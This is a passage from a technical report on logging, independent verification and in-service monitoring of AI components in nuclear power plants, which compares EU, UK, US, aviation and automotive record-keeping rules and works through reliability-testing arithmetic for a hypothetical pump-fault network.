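CEN also ties retention to the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This could be much longer than six months. Taken literally, the rule could require keeping logs for decades for a component that might contribute to a release of radiation, because some cancers appear long after exposure.

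Neither document yet has the legal effect that vendors want, which is that a product following it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A European standard gains that effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the first such citation for high-risk AI in October 2026, but it was for EN 18286, a quality management standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

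By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. Later listings differ on whether ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, is finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests a finished text, but lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international text as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, six months before the first duties begin.

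### Spain's guide to records

Until the standards are ready, vendors can consult supervisors' recommendations, such as the guide AESIA wrote with participants in a Spanish regulatory sandbox. The guide is not binding. Its December 2025 edition predates the change of dates, and AESIA plans to revise it.

The guide's method starts from the provider's list of risks. For each measure that reduces a risk, the provider decides whether it needs a record to show that the measure worked. In the pump monitor, one measure might be to display a caution whenever the plant leaves the tested power range. The matching record would contain the power level, the caution and the time it appeared.

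AESIA suggests logging many of the fields an investigator would want, including the model's version and settings, the source of the input data, the output, and the date and time of each action. It also recommends recording who opened the log, from where and with what permission. Deleting records requires authorisation and documentation, and nobody may destroy records in a legal case without permission.

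One example in the guide is an AI system that delivers insulin. Its record includes the dose, the patient's glucose level before and after, any alerts, and changes to the prescription. The level afterwards shows whether the dose worked. But the example leaves out the model version, even though AESIA's general list includes it. If a software update caused an overdose, investigators using only the fields in the example could see the harm but not connect it to the update.

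### Nuclear record duties that predate AI

American nuclear rules required operating records long before operators considered using AI. Criterion XVII of Appendix B requires enough records "to furnish evidence of activities affecting quality", including operating logs and the results of tests, inspections and audits. Inspection and test records must identify the observer, the findings, whether they were acceptable and the action taken on any deficiency. The operator sets retention periods in line with other rules, but if no rule specifies a period for a required record, the operator must keep it until the NRC terminates the plant's licence. NRC inspectors may examine the records.

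For a safety-related AI component, Criterion XVII would require records of the acceptance tests, the approval of a new model version and repairs to the sensors. It would not clearly require the 200 readings behind each output, or the scores from hours when nothing happened. Like the rest of Appendix B, it probably does not cover the pump monitor.

Separate rules require the operator to report certain events. If a failed pump leads to an unplanned reactor trip, the operator generally has to notify the NRC within four hours. It must also send a written report within 60 days, and the NRC normally publishes it. The report must describe the plant's condition, the sequence of events, what staff did, and the cause of each component failure, if known. It must also name the manufacturer and model of each failed component.

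These reports would cover an AI component only when its failure contributed to something serious. The 03:12 warning and the lost output that followed would not normally be reportable. The network could give a hundred false warnings without one appearing in a report. When a trip occurs, the manufacturer's model number would not identify the network's version. The operator might also truthfully write that the failure mode is unknown, because nobody can read it from the weights.

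In Britain, every nuclear site licence has conditions that require record-keeping. Condition 25 requires adequate records of the operation, inspection and maintenance of any plant that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can ask for copies. Condition 6 requires the operator to preserve records for 30 years unless ONR approves another period. Condition 7 covers the recording, investigation and reporting of incidents.

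The British wording, "may affect safety", is broader than the American term "safety-related", so an inspector could more easily apply the British conditions to the pump monitor. But the conditions do not specify what makes a record of an AI component adequate. The operator could afford to store 30 years of the monitor's raw and preprocessed readings, which would take up about 15,000 gigabytes. The high-speed vibration signal would take up 1.5 million gigabytes, so the operator could reasonably argue for keeping only selected recordings. Replay would also require preserving the old model versions for those 30 years.

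### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aviation rules specify what airlines must record. In the United States, large passenger jets built since August 2002 must record 88 parameters, including airspeed, control positions and engine thrust. The rules set a range, accuracy and sampling rate for each one. For example, the recorder must store vertical acceleration eight times a second. It must keep at least the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident, the airline has to preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask.

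Rules on access are stricter for the cockpit voice recorder. American investigators may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the recording, and the Federal Aviation Administration may not use the recording to penalise a pilot. These limits make it easier for pilots to accept constant recording. Control-room staff might also worry about a log that shows how quickly they respond to warnings.

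The list of required parameters grew because earlier lists had left out important evidence. Two Boeing 737s crashed, one in 1991 and one in 1994, after their rudders moved in a way the pilots had not commanded. One flight recorder stored 5 parameters and the other 13, but neither stored the rudder's position. Investigators needed more than four years to determine the probable cause of the second crash. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration expanded the list, which now includes the rudder and the pilots' pedals.

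UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. It requires each car to have a recorder that makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry must state the event, the reason for it where relevant, and the date and time to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version.

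The data must survive a crash and the loss of the car's power, and must be readable through a standard connection. National law determines how long the data must remain available and who may read them. A note in the regulation estimates that 2,500 entries would cover about six months of use.

These entries mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. In the Tempe crash, such a recorder could have shown that Uber's system was on and that the driver took the wheel. But she took it 0.02 seconds before the impact, so timestamps accurate to one second could not have shown which happened first. The recorder also would not have recorded the system's changing classifications of the pedestrian.

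UN countries have since worked on broader rules for automated driving. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote that June. The draft requires data recording, a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring and reporting on vehicles in service.

### Fixed lists or stated purposes

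Aviation rules and Regulation 157 list what must be recorded, while the AI Act mostly states purposes and lets the provider choose the events. A list is easier to enforce because an inspector can test whether a recorder stores the rudder position without debating its relevance. Investigators also get similar data from every manufacturer, so they can compare accidents and build common tools to read the recordings. A list also prevents vendors from leaving out a listed field because it might embarrass them.

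The 737 crashes show the main weakness of a list of required data. The list contains what its writers expected to matter, regulators can take years to change it, and manufacturers have little legal reason to record more. AI makes this worse because components vary so much that one list could hardly suit an insulin pump, a language model that searches maintenance procedures, and a network that reads 200 sensors.

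Stated purposes can cover all of these products, including future ones. They also let a vendor add events as it learns how a component fails. ISO/IEC acknowledge that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. But the party that chooses which events to log often has the most to lose from a complete log, and an authority may discover a poor choice only after an accident.

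For AI components in power plants, a short list of mandatory log fields would be a better minimum than the AI Act's purposes alone. The list could require the inputs, model version, output, time and human response for every decision, including decisions not to warn. Choosing these fields does not require predicting how the network might fail, so they are less likely to become outdated than a list of particular faults. The vendor could then use the Act's purposes to decide what else to record.

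| Rule | Who must record | What | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider and deployer each keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risks, monitoring after sale and operation | A period suited to the purpose, and at least six months | Authorities |
| US Appendix B, Criterion XVII | Nuclear operator | Evidence of quality, including operating logs, tests and inspections | As other rules specify, or until the licence ends | NRC inspectors |
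| US nuclear event reporting | Nuclear operator | Reactor trips and other listed events, with known causes | First notice often within hours; written report within 60 days | NRC, and normally the public |
| UK nuclear licence conditions | Nuclear operator | Adequate records of plant that may affect safety, and of incidents | 30 years, unless ONR approves another period | ONR |
| US flight data recorder rules | Airline | 88 parameters on newer large jets | Last 25 hours; at least 60 days after a serious accident | Airline and authorities, with stricter limits on voice recordings |
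| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturer fits the recorder | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures | As national law requires; 2,500 entries cover about six months | Those whom national law permits |

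## Independent verification before use

A log can show how a component behaves only after it starts running. Before the operator connects the pump monitor to the plant, most of the evidence about it comes from the vendor, who wants to sell it. Independent verification is a check by people who neither built the component nor answer to those who did.

### What makes a verifier independent

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Verifiers are technically independent if they work out for themselves what the component should do and choose how to check it. They are managerially independent if the developer's managers cannot tell them what to check or withhold their findings, and financially independent if the developer does not control their budget.

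A laboratory that the vendor hires to test the pump monitor may have excellent engineers and its own managers, but the vendor can choose a different one next time. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) lists leniency as the typical weakness of auditors chosen by the company they audit, because they want to be chosen again. The operator can reduce the problem by choosing the laboratory itself, fixing the tests and the fee in advance, and receiving every result directly.

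Separate management and funding do not guarantee technical independence. Suppose the operator pays another company to train a second network and compare its warnings with those of the first, but the company uses the vendor's training data. Both networks may then learn the same shortcut, such as reacting to a high motor current. If each network missed 10 percent of faults and the misses were independent, only 1 percent of faults would get past both. But if 8 percent of faults are of a kind missing from the shared data, and neither network detects them, at least 8 percent will get past both. To avoid this, the second company needs data from other pumps, labelled by other inspectors.

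The same difficulty arises with ordinary software. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, how to demonstrate that two complex computer-based protection systems will not tend to fail on the same demands is still an open question. At the Sizewell B reactor, the two protection systems together could fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The designers multiplied one in 1,000 for the main system by one in 10,000 for the backup, which they could justify only because the backup was simple hardware.

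A check is least independent when one AI model reviews the work of another from the same family. Adelard expects bought-in products to contain more and more code written by language models, and is particularly concerned about the use of these models to write and test software. Suppose a vendor has one language model write the code that scales the vibration readings, and a newer version of the same model review it. The two versions were probably trained on much of the same text, so if the first version's code treats a sensor's peak reading as an average, the second may fail to flag the error. The operator can measure how well the reviewer catches errors by planting known ones in the code, including some that the first version has actually made, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

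### Production excellence and confidence-building measures

ONR expects an operator to justify safety software in two parts. "Production excellence" is evidence that the supplier made the product well, from the first specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks on the finished product by a team independent of its suppliers.

For production excellence, the supplier follows accepted design standards, runs a quality management system and tests every function. People who did not specify or design the system validate it against its specification. After installation, the operator demonstrates that the system works with the rest of the plant, using tests devised by people who did not specify, design or manufacture it.

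If this evidence has gaps, the operator needs to address them with compensating activities. For example, if the pump monitor's vendor kept no record of who labelled the training data, two outside inspectors could relabel a sample and compare the results. The operator cannot also count this work as a confidence-building measure. It can use the same general technique for both purposes only if it varies the method, for instance by using a different analysis tool.

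The confidence-building team normally starts after the supplier has finished its own tests and corrections. If the team then finds many faults, the operator has to have them corrected, re-examine how the supplier made the product, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected version. Strength in either the supplier's production process or the independent checks may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound.

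The amount of checking depends on the safety class. For bought-in devices that contain software, *Challenges of licensing COTS digital components* (Bowell, 2019) lists six required measures for class 3, the lowest class: type tests, maintenance and inspection arrangements, an analysis of how the hardware can fail, commissioning tests, data on earlier use, and evidence of the manufacturer's record. Class 1 requires twelve, including code analysis, statistical testing and a review of the supplier's tools.

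ONR has not yet settled how to apply this approach to AI. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), regulators and nuclear companies discussed two proposed uses of AI that interprets images, and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. But ONR acknowledges that there may be no recognised consensus on suitable methods for assuring AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) treats how AI fits the two-part approach as a subject for research, and places the nuclear industry in the early stages of the first phase of that work. An operator could therefore submit a case for the pump monitor under today's rules, but would have to justify many of the methods used in it.

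### Which checks still work on a neural network

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Reviewers and software tools look for errors such as division by zero and trace how data move through the program. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to get the source code for every class, though vendors sometimes refuse. A design review may be enough for class 3. Class 2 may add checks of control and data flow, and class 1 requires more.

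This analysis still works on the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that converts units and compares the score with the threshold. It also works on the code that runs the network, but reveals little about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights. ONR also wants off-site tests to run every line of code at least once, because this exposes untested parts of a program. A neural network usually does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so the vendor could truthfully report 100 percent coverage after a single test on one healthy pump.

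Mathematical tools can prove some statements about a trained network, such as that the fault score stays below 0.80 whenever all 200 readings are within 1 percent of those in a particular healthy record. Such a proof is stronger evidence than testing a few thousand points in that region, but it holds only around that one record, and the calculation becomes much harder as networks grow. An engineer also has to be sure that "no warning" is the right answer throughout the region.

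Reviewing the vendor's tests is more important for AI than for ordinary software. With ordinary software, ONR expects independent reviewers to trace the tests to the specification. An AI component has no full specification, so the reviewers mainly have to examine the data. A ten-minute recording of a failing bearing contains 6,000 sets of readings from the pump monitor's sensors. If the vendor randomly assigns 80 percent of these sets to the training data and tests on the rest, the network can score well by recognising faults from its training data. Reviewers should check that the vendor kept all readings from each fault, and preferably from each pump, in either the training data or the test data.

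Verifiers should ask how many versions the vendor tried. Suppose a network that misses 10 percent of faults is tested on 44 new ones. It has only a 1 percent chance of catching them all, so a pass looks convincing. But if the vendor trains 20 such networks whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18 percent, and the vendor can submit that one. An outside verifier can prevent this by keeping the final test data secret and accepting only one version for testing. If that version fails, the next one should be tested on new faults.

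Tool review checks whether the software used to build a product could have introduced errors. ONR expects the developer to validate the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and to retest everything after changing the compiler unless the machine code stays the same. A neural network's training program has a similar role, turning data into weights. Its output is harder to check because the same data and program can produce different weights with a different random seed. An error in the training program may also go unnoticed because it only makes the network slightly less accurate.

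Tool review works better for the step that moves the trained network onto the plant's computer. Engineers often round the network's weights during this step to save memory. A verifier can run the original and rounded networks on the same million records and find every record on which only one gives a warning.

### How many tests a reliability claim needs

Statistical testing treats the component as a closed box, so in principle it applies to a neural network as readily as to code. The earlier calculation for missed bearing faults follows a general formula. If a protective function fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the verifier needs enough passes to bring this chance down to 1 − C:

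(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Demonstrating a failure probability of no more than one in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence requires 46,050 tests without a failure (4.60517 / 0.000100005). ONR accepts about 7,000 tests for the same probability in a plant-wide risk calculation, which uses best estimates at 50 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, 7,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of only about one in 1,500.

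For the version of the pump monitor that can trip the pump, a demand is a developing bearing fault, and the network succeeds if it stops the pump before serious damage. The table shows how many faults the verifier would need at 99 percent confidence. The last column assumes that the pumps at several plants develop a total of twelve bearing faults a year and that the vendor uses none of them for training.

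| Claimed chance of missing a fault | Where ONR uses the figure | Faults needed, with no misses | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Usual claim for class 3 | 44 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | Usual claim for class 2 | 459 | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for class 2 | 4,603 | 384 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Class 1, and the limit for any single computer-based safety system | 46,050 | 3,800 |

Computing time is a much smaller obstacle. At ten minutes each, 46,050 replays would take 320 days in real time, or about a month on ten copies of the system. Engineers could also simulate the missing faults, but thousands of simulations from one model of a bearing share that model's errors. If the model leaves out the effect of cold oil, none of the simulations will test the system under that condition.

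Without a sufficiently robust justification for a computer-based system, an operator can generally claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 under ONR's limit, which means assuming that the system will fail on roughly three demands in ten.

The formula covers missed faults but not false trips. ONR restricts statistical testing to systems that act on demand, whereas the pump network makes ten decisions a second, any of which could stop a healthy pump. An error rate of one in 10,000 decisions would mean about 86 wrong decisions a day. Limiting false trips to one in ten years would require an error rate of only about one wrong trip in three billion decisions.

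Verifiers can test this claim only with operating time. They would need 46 pump-years without a false trip for 99 percent confidence, or 30 for 95 percent. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a class 1 reactor safety system should run on site before active commissioning. If the operator ran the pump network for that long with its trip output disconnected, two running pumps would provide two pump-years.

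### What undoes the result

If the network misses one fault in the 46,050 tests, confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim falls from 99 to about 94 percent. A verifier who had planned in advance to allow one failure could still reach 99 percent with about 66,400 tests. But ONR requires the supplier to correct any failure and retest the revised version. For a neural network, the correction usually means retraining, which produces a different network, so the count of passed tests starts again from zero. The vendor has probably also added the missed fault to the training data, so the verifier needs a new fault to replace it in the tests.

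Unrepresentative tests can do more harm because nothing reveals the problem. ONR wants testers to choose tests at random from the conditions the system will face, in proportion to how often each occurs. Suppose 5 percent of bearing faults develop during start-up, and the network misses half of those. It will miss at least 2.5 percent of all faults in service, 250 times the claimed rate. The network can still pass all 46,050 tests if every test uses full-power data.

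The tests also have to be independent. A vendor could cut 46,050 short clips from recordings of 60 faults, but clips from the same failing bearing are nearly the same test. With 60 independent passes, the vendor can claim only that the miss rate is below about 7 percent, at 99 percent confidence. ONR also requires each test to start with the system in an identical state. If the network uses the past minute of readings, the tester has to reset those readings before each fault.

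Finally, testers need to know the right answer to each test. Inspectors may disagree about whether a worn bearing is already faulty. If they mislabel one recording in 1,000, about 46 of the tests will have the wrong expected answer, and even a perfect network will appear to fail them. Such data could not support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000.

The wider argument about the limits of testing comes from two papers published in 1993: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Both papers cover targets such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same arithmetic, one computer would have to run for about 525,000 years without a failure to show this with 99 percent confidence.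 Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, such as experience with similar products and a good development process, and concluded that even combined with testing it could not demonstrate such high reliability. Both papers concern ordinary software, but the same arithmetic applies to AI components.

### Why regulators say that no method exists

ONR's guide gives a formula for how many passed tests are needed to support a given failure probability, yet CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. These positions are consistent because the formula applies only if the tests are independent, match real demands and have known answers, and if nobody changes the system. It would apply to a neural network that met these conditions, but it is difficult to show that any set of tests meets them for a component with 200 inputs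 and no full specification.

Ordinary software does not fully meet the conditions either, so ONR relies mainly on engineering evidence, such as code analysis and design review, and uses statistical tests as support. Code analysis is much less useful for a neural network, so the tests would have to support more of the safety case than they do for ordinary software, even though they are harder to interpret. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC conclude that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

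Their statement may be too strong for modest claims. If a verifier collected 44 real faults from similar pumps without the vendor's involvement, and the network caught them all, that result would be reasonable evidence that the network misses fewer than 10 percent of such faults, but not evidence about how it performs on a new bearing design. Adelard consider it very difficult to estimate how likely an AI component is to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and note that this likelihood may change whenever the vendor retrains the component.

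For the most important safety functions, ONR avoids relying on such estimates. If a plant needs diverse systems for one of these functions and one system uses a computer, another should not use one.

### The American tabletop exercise

Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC have carried out a review of this kind as a paper exercise. Argonne's team prepared a mock safety application for AI condition monitoring, and Sandia's team developed a framework to evaluate it. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) described the exercise at an NRC workshop in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*

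The application used Argonne's PRO-AID software to monitor equipment that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. Argonne has such equipment at a test facility. It includes a cold trap, which cools the sodium until impurities separate from it. Engineers calibrate PRO-AID's physics model with training data and calculate the uncertainty of the model and the sensors. In operation, the program compares the model's predictions with the measurements, treats differences as symptoms, and ranks possible component and sensor faults by likelihood.

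The evaluation had two steps. The first determined whether the application was ready for review, using five criteria: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each criterion had four levels, from "not addressed" to "comprehensive". For performance, level 2 required testing on a broad benchmark, level 3 required testing on the specific task, and level 4 required tests with the end user and strong estimates of uncertainty. The pump monitor might reach level 3 for performance, since its vendor tested it on bearing faults, but a network that nobody can interpret would get level 1 for transparency.

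In the second step, the evaluators examined the safety of the whole system, looking for data errors, broken assumptions, tampering and misleading displays. Their questions to the applicants included how the applicants had divided the data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when staff removed a faulty sensor.

The longest group of questions concerned deployment. The evaluators asked how the applicants would set the detection threshold, decide when to recalibrate, tell a faulty sensor from a faulty component, and fit the program into existing maintenance procedures. They also asked how to check the program's estimates of its own uncertainty. For example, if the estimates are accurate and the program reports an 80 percent likelihood of a fault on 100 occasions, there should be a real fault on about 80 of them.

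Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider deployment carefully during research and that evaluators should examine it closely. They suggested using the five criteria as a readiness checklist and telling applicants in advance how the regulator will judge them. They also warned that the most accurate model might not produce the safest system.

They did not derive the required accuracy from its effect on safety, an important step they left for future work. For the pump monitor, if bearing faults occur once every two years and the plant can tolerate one wrecked pump in 20 years, the network can miss at most one fault in ten. A verifier could check this with 44 faults. Without such a calculation, the vendor might advertise 99 percent accuracy and nobody could tell whether that was too low or far higher than the plant needed.

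The exercise is a useful rehearsal, but it gives limited evidence about neural networks because PRO-AID is built around a physics model, and reviewers can check much of its reasoning against known equations. The presentation did not report a score for the application or whether it would have passed. Argonne and Sandia are both US Department of Energy laboratories, so the evaluators were less independent of the applicants than a regulator is of a commercial vendor.

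The team expected to publish its report in early 2026, but it may still be unpublished. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists five condition-monitoring reports that the NRC's research office had published in two years, and the team's report is not among them. In May 2026 the office was still developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes. A pump is an active component, so the finished framework might not cover the pump monitor.

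One of the five reports does suggest basing the amount of scrutiny on the equipment's importance to risk, whether the monitoring describes, diagnoses or predicts, what happens if it fails, and how mature the technology is. By these factors, the version that trips pumps would deserve more scrutiny than the version that only warns.

### Public bodies or private firms

Stein and colleagues compared audits in nine high-risk fields: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each field, they looked at who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

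Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with few companies, where they can handle the number of audits. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of auditing. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it.

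The case for private firms is mostly practical. They can hire specialists quickly and take on more work when demand rises, while a regulator may have a fixed budget and few machine-learning engineers. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Public bodies, however, have legal access to sensitive information and do not depend on the vendor for their next contract. Nuclear regulators charge operators fees, but an operator cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

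Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each field but do not measure how well the audits prevent harm, so their comparison does not show which arrangement works best. Their recommendations concern general-purpose AI models and exclude audits of products, such as a pump monitor. The nuclear case concerns cybersecurity, which is only part of what a verifier would check.

Stein and colleagues also consider auditors appointed by a public body. These auditors can combine specialist skills with more independence, although many currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also work as consultants. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. According to ONR, an industry forum helped pay Adelard to write parts of a mock safety case from the industry's perspective for a British trial in 2023. Adelard later wrote its analyses of AI for the regulator. The work was open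 and nobody has suggested that it was biased, but a regulator might find few verifiers with no ties to industry.

In the British approach, the operator arranges the independent checks and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the results. The checking team must be independent of the supplier, but it can work for the operator, which may want approval as much as the supplier does. For class 1 systems, ONR therefore also expects people outside the checking team to judge whether the chosen checks are adequate.

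For the pump monitor, a specialist firm could reasonably run the tests and the regulator judge the evidence. The operator would pay the firm, but the regulator would approve the choice of firm, receive all the results at the same time as the operator, and repeat a sample of the tests. Another firm would hold the secret test faults. The regulator's staff would need enough skill to recognise a poor test. The NRC has gained some relevant experience by developing and evaluating its own machine-learning anomaly detector for the recirculation pumps of boiling-water reactors.

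## Continuous monitoring in service

Testing before installation shows how an AI component performed on past data. After installation, sensors age, technicians replace parts and plant operations change, so the operator has to keep checking the component. Engineers call three ways of doing this "monitoring". A runtime monitor checks individual inputs and outputs and can intervene within seconds. Statistical surveillance checks for changes in the component's behaviour over weeks or months. Human supervision depends on staff noticing a problem and acting on it.

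| Kind of monitoring | What it can catch in the pump network | How fast | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | A frozen sensor, plant power outside the tested range, a command to stop two pumps at once | A tenth of a second to a few seconds | Wrong outputs that are within the limits |
| Statistical surveillance | A sensor slowly losing accuracy, a rise in false warnings | Days to months, and years for missed faults | A single wrong output |
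| Human supervision | A warning that a handheld meter contradicts, a noisy pump with no warning | Usually minutes | Rare errors by a network that is nearly always right |

### How a runtime monitor works

Adelard describes three types of runtime monitor. An environment monitor checks that the inputs and plant conditions are within the range the component was built for. A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the component. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits.

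The design is easiest to follow in a component that controls something. Suppose the vendor also sells a version of the pump network that sets the speed of the feedwater pumps to save electricity. A runtime monitor for it could work as follows:

1. The environment monitor checks that the plant is between 80 and 100 percent power and that every sensor has sent a new value in the past second.
2. The network proposes a pump speed.
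3. A limiter, built from ordinary software or hardware, keeps the speed between 4,000 and 5,000 revolutions a minute and lets it change by no more than 1 percent a second.
4. A conventional checker reads the water level in the steam generator from its own sensor and calculates whether the level will stay within limits for the next ten seconds.
5. If a check fails, a switch disconnects the network and gives control to the plant's ordinary level controller, which follows fixed rules.
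6. The system alerts the staff and logs the reason. The network stays disconnected until someone has found the cause.

The checker has to act early enough for the fallback to work. If the level can fall by half a percentage point a second and the ordinary controller needs four seconds to restore the flow, the checker must intervene at least two points above the level that trips the reactor, plus an allowance for sensor error.

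Feedwater control can fall back on a simpler controller because plants controlled feedwater long before neural networks existed. Adelard expect this to be unusual, since companies mostly use AI for jobs that conventional equipment cannot do, and so the fallback is likely to be a person. For the version that only gives warnings, the fallback would be manual inspection.

Choosing the limits is harder than enforcing them. Adelard distinguishes a safe region, in which the system causes no hazard, from an effective region, in which the supplier's specifications and tests suggest that it works. The plant's normal operating conditions should lie inside both. The pump network does not meet this requirement, because the plant passes through 62 percent power on its way to full power and the vendor tested the network only above 80 percent power. The operator could switch the network off below that level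 or have the vendor test it there.

An environment monitor can also accept conditions that are new to the network. Each of the 200 readings may be normal while their combination is new, such as a high flow with a low motor current. Researchers are developing methods to recognise such inputs, but Adelard advise against relying heavily on these methods yet.

Adelard are also cautious about health monitors, which usually depend on the component they are meant to check. The pump network's uncertainty range, for example, comes from running the same network 20 times. If the training data lacked a type of fault, all 20 runs could agree on the wrong answer. Adelard say nobody should treat such a confidence value as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation.

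### Whether a good checker makes the AI unnecessary

If a conventional checker could tell whether every output was correct, the plant could install the checker and leave out the AI. Adelard make this point themselves. The usual reply is that the checker has an easier job. Hundreds of pump speeds might keep the water level within limits, and the checker only has to reject those that would not. The AI has the harder job of finding the speed that uses the least electricity, but a mistake there only wastes power.

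The reply is strongest when engineers can test an output before using it. An AI tool that produces one good design among many bad ones can be useful, as long as conventional analysis can identify the good one. But safe limits alone don't justify using AI. Adelard note that a random number generator with bounded outputs could be just as safe, so the operator must also show that the AI does better than conventional equipment. Tight limits make this harder, because a network that can change the pump speed by only 1 percent has little room to save electricity.

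The reply does not hold when the danger is a missed warning. "No warning" is the correct output nearly all the time, so no fixed limit can rule it out. To detect the error, the checker would have to recognise the failing bearing itself, which is the network's job. The fixed vibration alarm is a partial substitute, but it sounds at 9.0 mm/s, and the bearing in the 03:12 example had reached only 7.1 mm/s. If the network had missed that fault, the alarm might have prevented the worst damage but would not have given an early warning.

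For the version that trips pumps, a simple checker can deal with one of the two possible errors. A rule that the network may stop only one main pump an hour would prevent identical networks from stopping all the pumps together, but it would not help when the network leaves a failing pump running.

### Drift and a test for it

Drift is a change over time in the input data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. Inputs drift when, for example, an ageing sensor reads 10 percent low, giving 6.4 mm/s instead of 7.1. The meaning drifts if the plant fits a new type of bearing that vibrates less before it fails, so that 4 mm/s now indicates the damage that 7 mm/s used to indicate. The sensors are still accurate, but the relationship the network learned no longer holds.

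Adelard consider AI more susceptible to drift than conventional software, because AI's accuracy depends on how often each condition appears in the training data. Training on a narrow range of conditions may make a network more accurate at first but more vulnerable to later changes. Some changes, such as those over a reactor core's life, are predictable. In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) used separate simulator data for the beginning, middle and end of the core's life to train networks that detect leaks in reactor coolant pumps.

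One way to detect input drift is to measure how far new data depart from a model of normal operation. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues built such a model at the NRC for the recirculation pumps of a simulated boiling-water reactor (*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, 2025). It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then approximately reconstructs them. They trained it on about four hours of full-power operation, with seven readings taken each second: reactor power, and the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps.

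The model reconstructs familiar readings well, so a large error suggests that something has changed. The error is the mean squared error, MSE = (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where xᵢ is a reading, x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction and N is the number of readings. In normal operation, it averaged 0.618 with a standard deviation of 0.0605.

Villarreal and colleagues used the error to detect sudden pump faults. An operator could use the same figures to test for slow drift:

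1. Calculate the error once every 15 minutes and average the day's 96 results.
2. Work out how much this average should vary by chance. If the results are independent, its standard deviation is 0.0605/√96, or about 0.0062.
3. Set the limit three standard deviations above the normal average, at about 0.637. If nothing has changed, chance alone will push the daily average over the limit about once in two years.
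4. Compare each day's average with the limit.

Suppose an ageing sensor raises the average error from 0.618 to 0.650. The increase is half the normal variation in a single result, so one check would probably not reveal it, but the daily average would exceed the limit on about 98 percent of days.

In a real plant, results taken 15 minutes apart are not fully independent, because load and water temperature change slowly. The operator should therefore base the limit on how much the daily averages varied over a long period of normal operation. When a daily average passes the limit, engineers still have to find out whether the cause is a bad sensor, a worn pump or a harmless change in how the plant runs.

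This test cannot detect drift in meaning, because the readings may look normal, so the operator has to compare the network's outputs with what inspectors find. Suppose inspectors have usually confirmed 82 percent of warnings. If they confirm only 33 of the next 50, the network has probably become less accurate, since a result that low would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

### How a small error rate produces many false alarms

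If a check gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times and the system runs it every minute, or 1,440 times a day, it will produce about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If the pump develops one bearing fault every two years, staff will receive more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one. To limit false alarms to one a month, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be about 0.000023.

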